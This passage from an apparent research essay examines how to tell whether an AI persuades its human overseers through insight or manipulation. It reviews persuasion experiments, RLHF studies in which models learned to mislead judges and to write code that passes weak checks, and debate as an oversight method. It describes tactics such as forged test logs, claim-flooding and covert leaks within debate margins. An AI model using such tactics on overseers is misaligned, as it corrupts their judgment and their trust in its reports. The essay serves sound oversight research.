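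Forgetting can make a dose-response curve level off whether the conversations inform someone or deceive her. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points, and 40% of her accumulated shift remains by the next one. Her total shift right after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and it would never reach 17.

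The quiz by Liu and colleagues measured compliance over ten questions, as people had more contact with their adviser. Compliance is the rate at which people gave the answer their adviser argued for. The table shows how much it changed with each additional question.

| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 points (not significant) | −1.58 points |
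| DeepSeek v3 | −0.43 points (not significant) | −1.29 points |
| Human | +0.24 points (not significant) | −0.03 points (not significant) |

From the first question to the last, Claude's slopes amount to a fall of about 14 points when it argued for wrong answers and 4 when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues tested the AI slopes against the human ones but do not report a test of the wrong-answer slope against the right-answer slope, so this gap does not establish that people were learning to recognise Claude's false arguments. Even when one slope is significant and the other isn't, the difference between them may not be significant. A rough calculation from the published significance levels, treating the slopes as independent, puts the difference at 1.1 points per question for Claude, with a standard error of about 0.5, which would just pass the usual threshold. The difference of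 0.9 points for DeepSeek would not.

Even a real difference could come from general caution. People were close to evenly split over Claude's wrong answers (45.7% compliance) but mostly accepted its right ones (88.6%). A slight rise in caution changes many more answers where people are evenly split than where nearly everyone agrees. In the signal detection model, a uniform rise in caution that lowered compliance with wrong answers by 1.58 points would lower compliance with right answers by about 0.8. The observed figure of 0.45 is within the margin of error. For DeepSeek, the model predicts about 0.5, very close to the observed 0.43. The quiz takers may have become better at spotting falsehoods, but these slopes would look much the same if they had only become more reluctant to agree.

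The same Claude also argued for both right and wrong answers, so the slopes don't compare an honest adviser with a dishonest one. Anyone who caught Claude in a falsehood had a reason to doubt it when it next told the truth. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. With human advisers, the same experience made almost no difference. People who can confidently resist a false argument probably know more than average, which may explain some of the fall with Claude.

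Tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because compliance did not fall when people took the same ten-question quiz with human advisers. Style is harder to rule out. A later Claude model counted repetitive rhetorical features in the conversations and found an average of 5.31 for Claude and 5.74 for DeepSeek, compared with 3.12 for humans. People may have grown wary of the AI's habits of speech, which an honest AI would also have.

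A better experiment would divide people into three groups, with advisers that argue for the truth on all, 90% or half of the questions, and compare how compliance changes with more contact in each group. A discerning overseer's trust should come to match the adviser's reliability. If trust rises equally in all three groups, contact is making people more agreeable but no better at judging how reliable their adviser is.

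### Four weeks and four messages

Longer contact brings its own difficulties. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, a project in which 770 people in Italy had four weekly conversations with a language model. Each person kept the same model and the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) throughout. After every session they rated how strongly they held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their view.

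Convictions were mostly stable. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less so, and the median week-to-week change across all ratings was about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Reports of opinion change varied more, and people who trusted language models tended to report more of it. Someone may therefore feel that a conversation has influenced her even though her conviction hasn't changed.

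The study's title is stronger than its design allows. Everyone in the analysis had the same four conversations, and Carrillo and colleagues describe no group that went without them, so the effect of more contact can't be separated from the effect of time. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 completed all four sessions, and those who dropped out may have responded differently. In the first three rounds, the interface also offered users ready-made challenges to the AI, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have made them more resistant than usual.

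Rational updating would also produce roughly this stability, because by the fourth week a person discussing climate change with the same model has probably heard its main arguments. The reviewer, however, sees new proposals every day, so a flat curve on one topic would not rule out steady drift across her work.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines contact on a much smaller scale. On a platform called PersuasionTrace, GPT-5 argued with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", usually over four messages, and the people rated their belief after each one. The researchers sorted 84 of these belief traces into two groups. In 44, belief barely moved, ending an average of 0.04 closer to GPT-5's position on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, it moved by an average of 0.44, mostly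 early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

Early movement makes sense if GPT-5 opened with its best arguments. A simple before-and-after measurement would miss the return. The first message's effect may have faded as people reflected on it, or people may just have thought of counterarguments. Regression to the mean may also have contributed to the early movement, because GPT-5 always argued against the side a person had started on.

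Moore and colleagues warn that the two groups mostly reflect how much people moved overall, and that asking for a belief after every message may encourage people to give stable answers. The claims were also largely matters of opinion that had no correct answer to check against. The study is useful to an auditor mainly for its method. Recording the reviewer's credence after each message would show which message moved her, and the auditor could then check whether that message contained a new reason.

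### Repetition and confident wording

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. An auditor who finds that repetition sways a reviewer should therefore check whether the reviewer is also swayed when a source with no stake in the matter repeats the claim. If so, the reviewer has a common human weakness, and whether the system exploits it depends on how often the system repeats itself in ordinary work.

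Moore and colleagues tested repetition without argument on simulated people. Their "naive" persuader sent the same sentence every turn, stating either that the claim was true or that it was false. Two of the simulated people were ordinary language models playing a role, and repetition moved both further than GPT-5's arguments did, by 0.076 and 0.098 on the 0 to 1 scale. A third simulation, which kept explicit probabilities for a network of related beliefs and updated them by rule, moved 0.069 less under repetition than under argument.

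The repeated sentence came second with one of the role-playing models and first with the other, in a ranking that also included five leading models as persuaders. It came last with the rule-based simulation. An AI overseer might be just as easy to move as the role-playing models, though they were imitating members of the public, not judging code, and a model may expect a person in such a conversation to give way. Dutta and Moharir's AI judges, by contrast, changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when the researchers repeated the original prompt, although this repeated the question and not a claim about the answer. An auditor could easily test a particular AI overseer by sending it the same assertion several times and recording its credence after each.

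The evidence on confident wording is mixed. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, emphatic words such as "completely" were associated with greater compliance, but DeepSeek used more of them than Claude did and was less persuasive overall. Moore and colleagues found that people changed their positions less when GPT-5 relied more on authority. That sample had only 32 people, but they found a similar association in 750 earlier debates. These are all correlations, so another feature of the messages could be responsible.

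Responding to confidence is sometimes reasonable. If the system is right 95% of the time when it says "certainly" and 60% of the time when it says "probably", these words are evidence and the reviewer should respond to them. The auditor can remove this justification by writing a confident and a cautious version of the same arguments and choosing at random which one the reviewer sees. If the reviewer knows the tone was chosen at random, it should have no effect on her credence. If she doesn't know, some effect may be reasonable, and the auditor has to compare it with how well the system's confidence has matched its accuracy in the past.

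### More claims

If an overseer is learning from evidence, a message with more relevant facts should move her further. Her response should also depend on whether the claims are true, relevant and new, at least where she can check. A manipulative system could exploit her by supplying more claims than she can check, since she may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong argument.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Some instructions called for personal stories or appeals to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation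 was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

The additional claims were often wrong, though the results so far look like insight and people also reported learning more from conversations with more claims. A fact-checking model rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional human checkers. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore about doubled the number of accurate claims, from at most about 8 to roughly 15, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from at most about 2 to 9 or 10.

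It is unclear whether the inaccurate claims made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasiveness did not change significantly. This was a weak test because the share rose so little. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no evidence that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The inaccurate claims may just be a by-product of a model generating as many factual claims as it can.

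The researchers randomised the instructions, which changed the tone and content of the conversation as well as the number of claims. The number of claims accounted for only 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions.

An auditor could run a more decisive test by showing some reviewers five sound facts about a code change, others the same five facts reworded as 20 claims, and others 20 separate sound facts. If reviewers are responding to evidence, the reworded version should shift their views about as much as the original five facts, and the 20 separate facts should shift them more. If the reworded version shifts their views as much as the 20 separate facts do, they are responding to the number of claims.

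### Stronger optimisation

The dose can also be how hard the developer has trained the system to win approval. If overseers approve work because it is correct, this training should raise approval and correctness together. If the system is learning to exploit overseers' mistakes, approval should rise faster than correctness. This comparison needs an answer key, but it is more informative than most because it directly measures whether the system becomes more accurate as it becomes more persuasive.

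Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score highly with a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers applied it to two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences among chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests of their own.

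Thirty-five hired judges then had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 hired students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when they were right.

| | Answers, reward from similar arguments | Answers, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
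| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Rose by 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the first reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, while the programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong.

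The study by Wen and colleagues compares only two doses, before and after training, so it can't show whether more training would have continued the trend. The judges also had little time, and the models are far behind current ones. The study is still a clear example of approval rising without a rise in correctness, a pattern that a truthful system would rarely produce.

Hackenburg and colleagues later tested optimisation for persuasion directly. Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so they measured the accuracy of individual claims instead. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At every turn, a chat model drafted 12 replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and the trained model picked the one to send. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points from 7.3 and lowered the share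 of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain in persuasion, so most of it probably came from something other than the number of claims.

Other forms of training had different effects. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. Picking the most persuasive reply increased persuasion less in models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, adding 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between them, so this isn't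 a controlled test of optimisation.

Greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, larger ones were more accurate and also more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. A system might well improve its overseer's verdicts if it becomes more persuasive because it has more information, but might make them worse if somebody selected it for persuasion. The result can also depend on whether the system has an opponent. In debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but this did not happen with a single consultant.

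The researchers also estimated the effect of combining everything that had made the AI more persuasive. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. They contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate instead of 16%. An auditor who saw only the increase in persuasion could mistake it for better teaching.

### Which patterns separate insight from manipulation

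The table ranks the patterns by how well they distinguish the two explanations, assuming that the auditor has set the dose at random.

| As the dose rises | If the overseer is gaining insight | If the system is manipulating her | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence in false answers on randomly assigned sides rises | Unlikely | Likely | Well |
| Stronger optimisation raises approval but not correctness | Unlikely | Likely | Well |
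| She keeps moving when the system only repeats itself | Unlikely | Quite likely | Fairly well |
| Confident wording moves her when a coin chose the wording | Possible | Quite likely | Moderately |
| More claims persuade her more, while their accuracy falls | Possible | Likely | Weakly |
| Drift levels off, speeds up or declines | Possible | Possible | Hardly |
| Drift rises | Likely | Likely | Hardly |

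The first pattern is the most informative because it conflicts with a general result in probability theory. If an overseer is calibrated and reasons correctly, more information should on average lower her credence in a false answer, even if the information comes from someone arguing for that answer. The auditor must use credences because the result may not hold for verdicts. In the prosecutor example, the judge went from convicting none of the innocent defendants to convicting three in seven, although her average credence in their guilt fell from 0.30 to 0.21.

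A flat dose-response curve doesn't rule out manipulation. If the system shows a reviewer a forged test log for a code change, that log may convince her completely, and a second would add nothing. An auditor comparing one dose with ten would find no difference and might conclude that the system had little influence. Every dose-response experiment therefore needs a group with a dose of zero, which would reveal the effect of the first dose.

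A curve that keeps rising does not prove manipulation either. A reviewer who learns something about the program from each explanation can keep improving for years, because the program keeps changing and each proposal raises new questions. But her agreement with the system should have a limit. If the system is right about 90% of changes and she becomes a perfect judge of code, she will agree with it 90% of the time. If her agreement climbs to 98%, she must be accepting some of its mistakes. That may be reasonable, but it means she is deferring to the system as well as learning from it.

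Rare deception could escape all of these tests, just as it barely shows in total drift. If the system lies about one proposal in 60 and an auditor doubles the number of explanations the reviewer reads, almost all of the added explanations will be honest. To detect the deception, the auditor would have to vary the dose on the kind of proposal the system has a reason to lie about.

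## Debates in which one side argues for a false answer

An auditor who varies the dose has to guess which proposals the system has a reason to lie about. A second AI with access to the same code could look for lies in every proposal and tell the reviewer what it found. Debate experiments test whether judges reach better verdicts when they hear from such an opponent.

### The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

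*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because any lie gives the opponent something to refute. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

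One of their examples is about where to go on holiday. The first debater suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped too early could easily choose the wrong place. But she never has to hear every argument about the two places, because if both debaters always make their strongest reply, a single line of argument is enough to show which answer is better.

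A mathematical example shows how a judge can settle a question she can't answer herself. A debater who states how many prime numbers there are below a million must also state how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The first debater then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime.

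In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in NP by checking one adviser's answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to reach that limit.

Debate also can't work if the debaters can fake the evidence. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In a small first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing real pixels from it. The debate raised the accuracy of the judge, another program that saw only six pixels, from 59.4% to 88.9%. An opponent could expose a forged test log to the software reviewer only if she could check it, for example against the records of the server that ran the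 tests.

### What an opponent adds to a study of drift

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, so the overseer agrees with one of them whichever answer she picks. Her agreement with an AI is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and there is no single "AI's position" for her to drift toward. An experimenter can still measure how often she picks the true answer.

The signal detection model from the planted questions shows why this matters. Suppose the reviewer judges as she did in January, and the system then picks up a tactic, such as a reassuring tone, that makes every claim seem more convincing by the same amount. The table shows how her verdicts change when half the claims are false. In the last column, two advisers both use the tactic, and she picks the answer with the stronger case.

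| Boost from the tactic, in standard deviations | True claims accepted, one adviser | False claims accepted, one adviser | Correct verdicts, one adviser | Correct verdicts, two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 67% | 76% |
| 1 | 93% | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 53% | 76% |

The tactic pushes her accuracy toward that of a coin toss when she has one adviser, but its effects cancel out when she has two. Her accuracy also starts higher with two advisers, because two cases give her more information than one, at least if her impressions of them are independent.

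In this model, accuracy in debate rises only if the advisers improve at something that helps the true side more than the false side, such as finding evidence. If they improve at something that helps the false side more, accuracy falls in debate too, and the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is false for that kind of question.

### Debates between people about short stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about science fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Only the advisers could read the story, but they could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge stated a credence after every round and decided when to stop. Prior knowledge helped little because the stories were fictional, and judges began with a credence between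 0.45 and 0.55 in 91% of the debates.

The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as both advisers and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human advisers in some of the 413 sessions. A lone consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Share of correct verdicts | Human advisers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | about 88% | 74% |
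| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |

The 88% is a calculation that assumes exactly half of the human consultants argued for the right answer. The other figures come from Michael and colleagues.

Judges accepted 88% of the human consultants' true answers and 40% of their false ones, so they sided with the consultants about 64% of the time. From an even start, that is a drift of about 14 points toward the consultant. When an opponent argued the other side, judges accepted only 16% of false answers, while their acceptance of true answers fell slightly, to about 84%.

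GPT-4's results look different because it argued badly for wrong answers. Judges who caught it in a clumsy lie knew which side it was on, but could be unsure when it was honest. Judges sided with GPT-4 about 44% of the time, though with only 76 sessions this is not clearly different from half. It was also a poor debater, and more than a third of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotes. An auditor can't count on this clumsiness now, since newer models misled people quite successfully in the quiz and conspiracy experiments.

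The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent was useful. In 52% of the mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent could have revealed. In debates between people, 46% of the mistakes involved an honest debater who didn't use important evidence. In a third of the mistakes, including some of the same ones, the judge had stopped after one round or just after changing her mind, so nobody had a chance to reply. Michael and colleagues expect consultancy to get worse and debate to get better as advisers become more skilled, but they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also become more skilled.

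The difference between 84% and 74% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also not fully randomised, since the researchers added consultancy some months after the first debates and the participants changed over that time.

A more important qualification is that the consultants argued for false answers half the time. On these figures, judges would have reached more accurate verdicts with a lone adviser than with debate if the adviser had argued for the false answer in fewer than about one case in seven. This assumes that judges would have responded to each argument in the same way, and the exact threshold is very uncertain. But it shows that an opponent is most valuable when there is a serious chance that the adviser is wrong or dishonest, and might do slight harm when there isn't.

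### The same dose with opposite effects

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions but gave both advisory roles to AI models. The strongest was GPT-4-Turbo, which is far behind current models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, and AI judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. As before, the wrong answer had an advocate in half of the consultancies and in every debate.

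The researchers then varied how persuasive the advisers were. For each turn, one model wrote several arguments and another picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Picking from 16 arguments optimises more strongly than picking from four. The selecting model hadn't seen the story and wasn't told which answer was correct, so it could only select for persuasiveness.

The AI judges became less accurate as the lone consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The stories, the judges and the method of selection were the same in both settings. Some of the variation in persuasiveness came from using different models, but both trends also appeared when the researchers looked only at GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 with different numbers of arguments to choose from.

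In the signal detection example, a tactic that works equally well for true and false claims lowers accuracy with one adviser and leaves it unchanged with two. The rise in accuracy under debate therefore suggests that selection also favoured something that helps the true side more. Verified quotes are a likely candidate, because the stronger debaters used more of them. Among consultants, selection helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models were already good at defending correct answers because their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, so most of the room for improvement was in deception.

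Taking the majority of several verdicts from an AI judge removed 19% of its errors in debate, but lowered its accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. A majority vote removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but a consultant who has misled the judge will usually mislead it every time.

The quotation tool was probably essential. When the researchers removed it and left only free argument, AI judges became less accurate in both settings. When they allowed only quotes, the judges were more accurate than when they saw both quotes and argument. So free argument helped the wrong side even with an opponent present. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

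The fall in judge accuracy under consultancy may partly reflect an unusually agreeable judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When half of the consultants are wrong, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time. A less agreeable judge might have shown a smaller fall or none.

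### Hearing both sides without hearing rebuttals

To test this, Arnesen and colleagues first trained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts so that it no longer favoured whoever was speaking. They then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about the stories and another to persuade the judge as a lone consultant. The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training, and the judge became 4 points more accurate. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy with the consultant showed no clear trend.

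The training also changed how the models argued. It increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96% and reduced the number in the consultant's by 70%, though this drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of what the trained consultant quoted was repeated from its first. When GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judged the same models, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit the original judge's weaknesses. An auditor could run the same check by showing the system's arguments to a second overseer who has never dealt with it, and treat those that persuade only the usual overseer as suspicious.

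In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and hears the advisers respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues used two additional settings to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Setting | What the judge reads | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
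| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Double consultancy, in which the advisers don't reply to each other, accounted for seven of the nine points separating debate from single consultancy. The other two may not come from rebuttals either, since the researchers had trained the advisers in debate to face an opponent and those in double consultancy to persuade alone. Verdicts were also as accurate after one round of debate, in which nobody could reply, as after two.

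This weakens the link between these experiments and the claim by Irving and colleagues. The true answer had an advantage, but the experiments provide little evidence that it came from the opponent refuting the lies. The true answer may just have had better evidence in the story, which became obvious once the judge could compare the two cases. Small models may also be too weak at rebuttal for their rebuttals to affect the result. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues rated GPT-4 much lower than people at responding to the other side's arguments.

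An auditor could get much of the benefit of a debate with fairly little effort. For each proposed change, a second AI would write the best case against it without seeing the argument for it, and the reviewer would read both. If her approvals drop sharply, the original arguments had persuaded her partly because she never saw the opposing case.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who, unlike those of the science fiction stories, had a reason to prefer one answer. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The correct answers for the 121 claims came from scientific papers. Each judge gave a verdict, then either questioned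 a single GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the truth about half the time, or followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and then gave a second verdict. The consultant and the debaters could all cite reference sources.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final verdicts were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. This gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

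Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Those last two figures differ mainly because the groups responded differently to a lone consultant, which lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptics by 5. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the advantage of debate depended on prior belief, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The published figures also let us calculate drift in consultancy. The consultant opposed the judge's first verdict in 223 sessions, and the judge switched to its side in 133 of them. It supported the first verdict in the other 225, and the judge switched away in 31 of those. On net, 102 of 448 verdicts, or 23 percentage points, moved toward the AI's position. The two groups of sessions were nearly equal in size, so random changes of mind can't explain this. Despite this large drift, the judges' overall accuracy hardly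 changed.

The next table separates the changes of verdict into corrections and new errors, as shares of all sessions.

| | Mainstream, consultancy | Mainstream, debate | Sceptical, consultancy | Sceptical, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 15.4% | 15.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Right to wrong | 22.9% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Share of changes that were corrections | 40% | 64% | 57% | 62% |

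Among mainstream judges, debate produced nearly the same number of corrections as consultancy and fewer than half as many new errors. This is the clearest example in these experiments of an opponent preventing most persuasion toward false answers while barely affecting persuasion toward true ones. The pattern was weaker among sceptics, for whom debate also produced slightly fewer corrections than consultancy.

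Among judges whose initial confidence was at least 70%, debate corrected a smaller share of wrong verdicts than consultancy did (33.3% versus 41.9%). This difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.29), but a plausible explanation is that the second debater gave judges reasons to keep a mistaken view. If a manipulative system convinces a reviewer of something false before the auditor brings in an opponent, the system's replies may help the reviewer defend that belief.

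People were also overconfident in both settings. Rahman and colleagues scored judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a credence and the outcome (lower is better). Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so judges' credences after debate were only slightly better than that.

These results with human judges are all about COVID-19 claims. The researchers tested climate claims only with AI judges, so it remains uncertain whether debate would help people with strong opinions about climate change in the same way.

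### Judges who know which answer the AI prefers

According to Recchia and colleagues, the judge in an ideal debate has no initial opinion and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. In practice she often knows or can guess which side that is, and may lean toward it before she hears any argument.

Their main experiment, which was not a debate, shows how strong this tendency can be. They gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. The research made them more confident even in wrong answers, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4. They ended up right on 73 to 74% of the questions, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored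 by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

An opponent would have a reason to find the contradiction these people missed, but a preliminary experiment with 192 people gave this idea only slight support. People were right 69% of the time when they could question GPT-3.5 freely, and 73% when they also read a short case for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which an oversight method has helped human judges do better than they would with a leading model that chooses which answer to defend. Such a model is right much more often than the consultants in debate experiments, so it is harder to improve on.

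In her daily work, the reviewer always knows which side the system is on, because it wrote the change. In a test, the auditor could give her two versions of the same change, one sound and one with a known flaw, and hide which one the system prefers. A coin toss would decide which adviser defends each version. She could then favour the system only if she recognised its style.

### Using an opponent in an audit

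On ordinary proposals, the auditor can choose at random whether the reviewer reads only the system's argument or also an opponent's reply. Suppose the reviewer's verdicts drift 14 points toward the system's positions when she reads its arguments alone, and 3 points when an opponent replies. Most of the drift depended on her hearing only one side. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the system was wrong, because a skilled opponent might talk her out of a sound approval.

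The results of Michael and colleagues give a rough idea of how much to conclude. Out of 100 true answers and 100 false ones, a lone human consultant would persuade judges of about 88 true and 40 false. In debate, judges would accept 84 true and 16 false. If every answer that wins in debate would also have won with a lone consultant, adding an opponent stops judges from accepting 4 of the 88 true answers and 24 of the 40 false ones.

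The reviewer is therefore about 13 times as likely to abandon an accepted answer after hearing the opponent if it is false (60%) as if it is true (4.5%). She is only about 2.4 times as likely to keep it if it is true (95%) as if it is false (40%). Suppose a tenth of the claims she has accepted from the system are false. The chance that a given claim is false then rises to 59% if she abandons it after hearing the opponent, and falls to about 4% if she keeps it. The figure of 13 is fragile, since it would drop to 6 if an opponent got her to abandon 10% of true answers instead of 4.5%. Even then, abandoning an answer would be much stronger evidence that it is false than keeping it would be that it is true.

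Drift that survives the debate is more credible when the opponent is better at finding flaws. Suppose the opponent misses the flaw in half of the false claims, so that the reviewer still believes them, and does as well as the human debaters on the rest. False claims then survive 70% of the time, and a true claim is only 1.4 times as likely to survive as a false one. If the opponent never finds a flaw, survival is no evidence that a claim is true. The auditor should therefore test the opponent first, by giving it code with planted flaws and counting how many it finds.

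The opponent also has to be independent. Two copies of one model are equally capable, which makes the contest fair, but neither will point out a mistake they share. More practice at debating wouldn't fix this, because the opponent still wouldn't detect the mistake. If the system is trying to manipulate the reviewer, a copy of it might also withhold the argument that would expose them both. A model from another developer or a human expert would be a better choice, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes.

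Assigned debaters may also differ from a system that believes what it says, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they defend their own beliefs. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so convoluted that no opponent can find the false step efficiently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, and repeats a warning from earlier research that debate helps only judges who are already reasonably capable. Khan and colleagues found some sign of this when they used GPT-3.5 as a judge, because its accuracy dropped considerably when debates went beyond two rounds.

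An opponent can sometimes expose a system's illegitimate means even when its conclusion is true. If the system invents a senior engineer's endorsement for a sound change, the opponent can ask the engineer. The reviewer may then reject the change because she has learned that the system lied. Something similar happened in a few of the debates Michael and colleagues studied: the debater with the right answer said something false, the opponent exposed it, and the judge chose the wrong answer. The auditor should record why the reviewer changed her mind, because a reversal like this is evidence that the system manipulated her, but not that its conclusion was wrong.

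Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can leave room for manipulation on other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this mathematically, without an experiment. In their form of debate, one AI estimates a probability for each step of a long computation, and the other can challenge any estimate it thinks is wrong. The judge rejects a challenged estimate only if it is off by more than a set margin. The first AI can therefore shift its estimates slightly up or down within that margin, according to a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Each shift is too small to lose the debate, but the total information they reveal can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a persistent lean over many rounds, which reduces the problem but requires more work from the judge.

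An AI that argues in words would have similar freedom to choose which true things to mention. Several sound arguments usually apply to a code change, and the AI could always pick the one that makes a particular colleague's earlier work look careless. Its opponent would have little reason to object, since the argument is sound and the debate is about the change. After six months, the reviewer might have approved all the right changes but lost her trust in a good engineer. To notice this, the auditor would have to record the reviewer's credences on some questions outside the debates.

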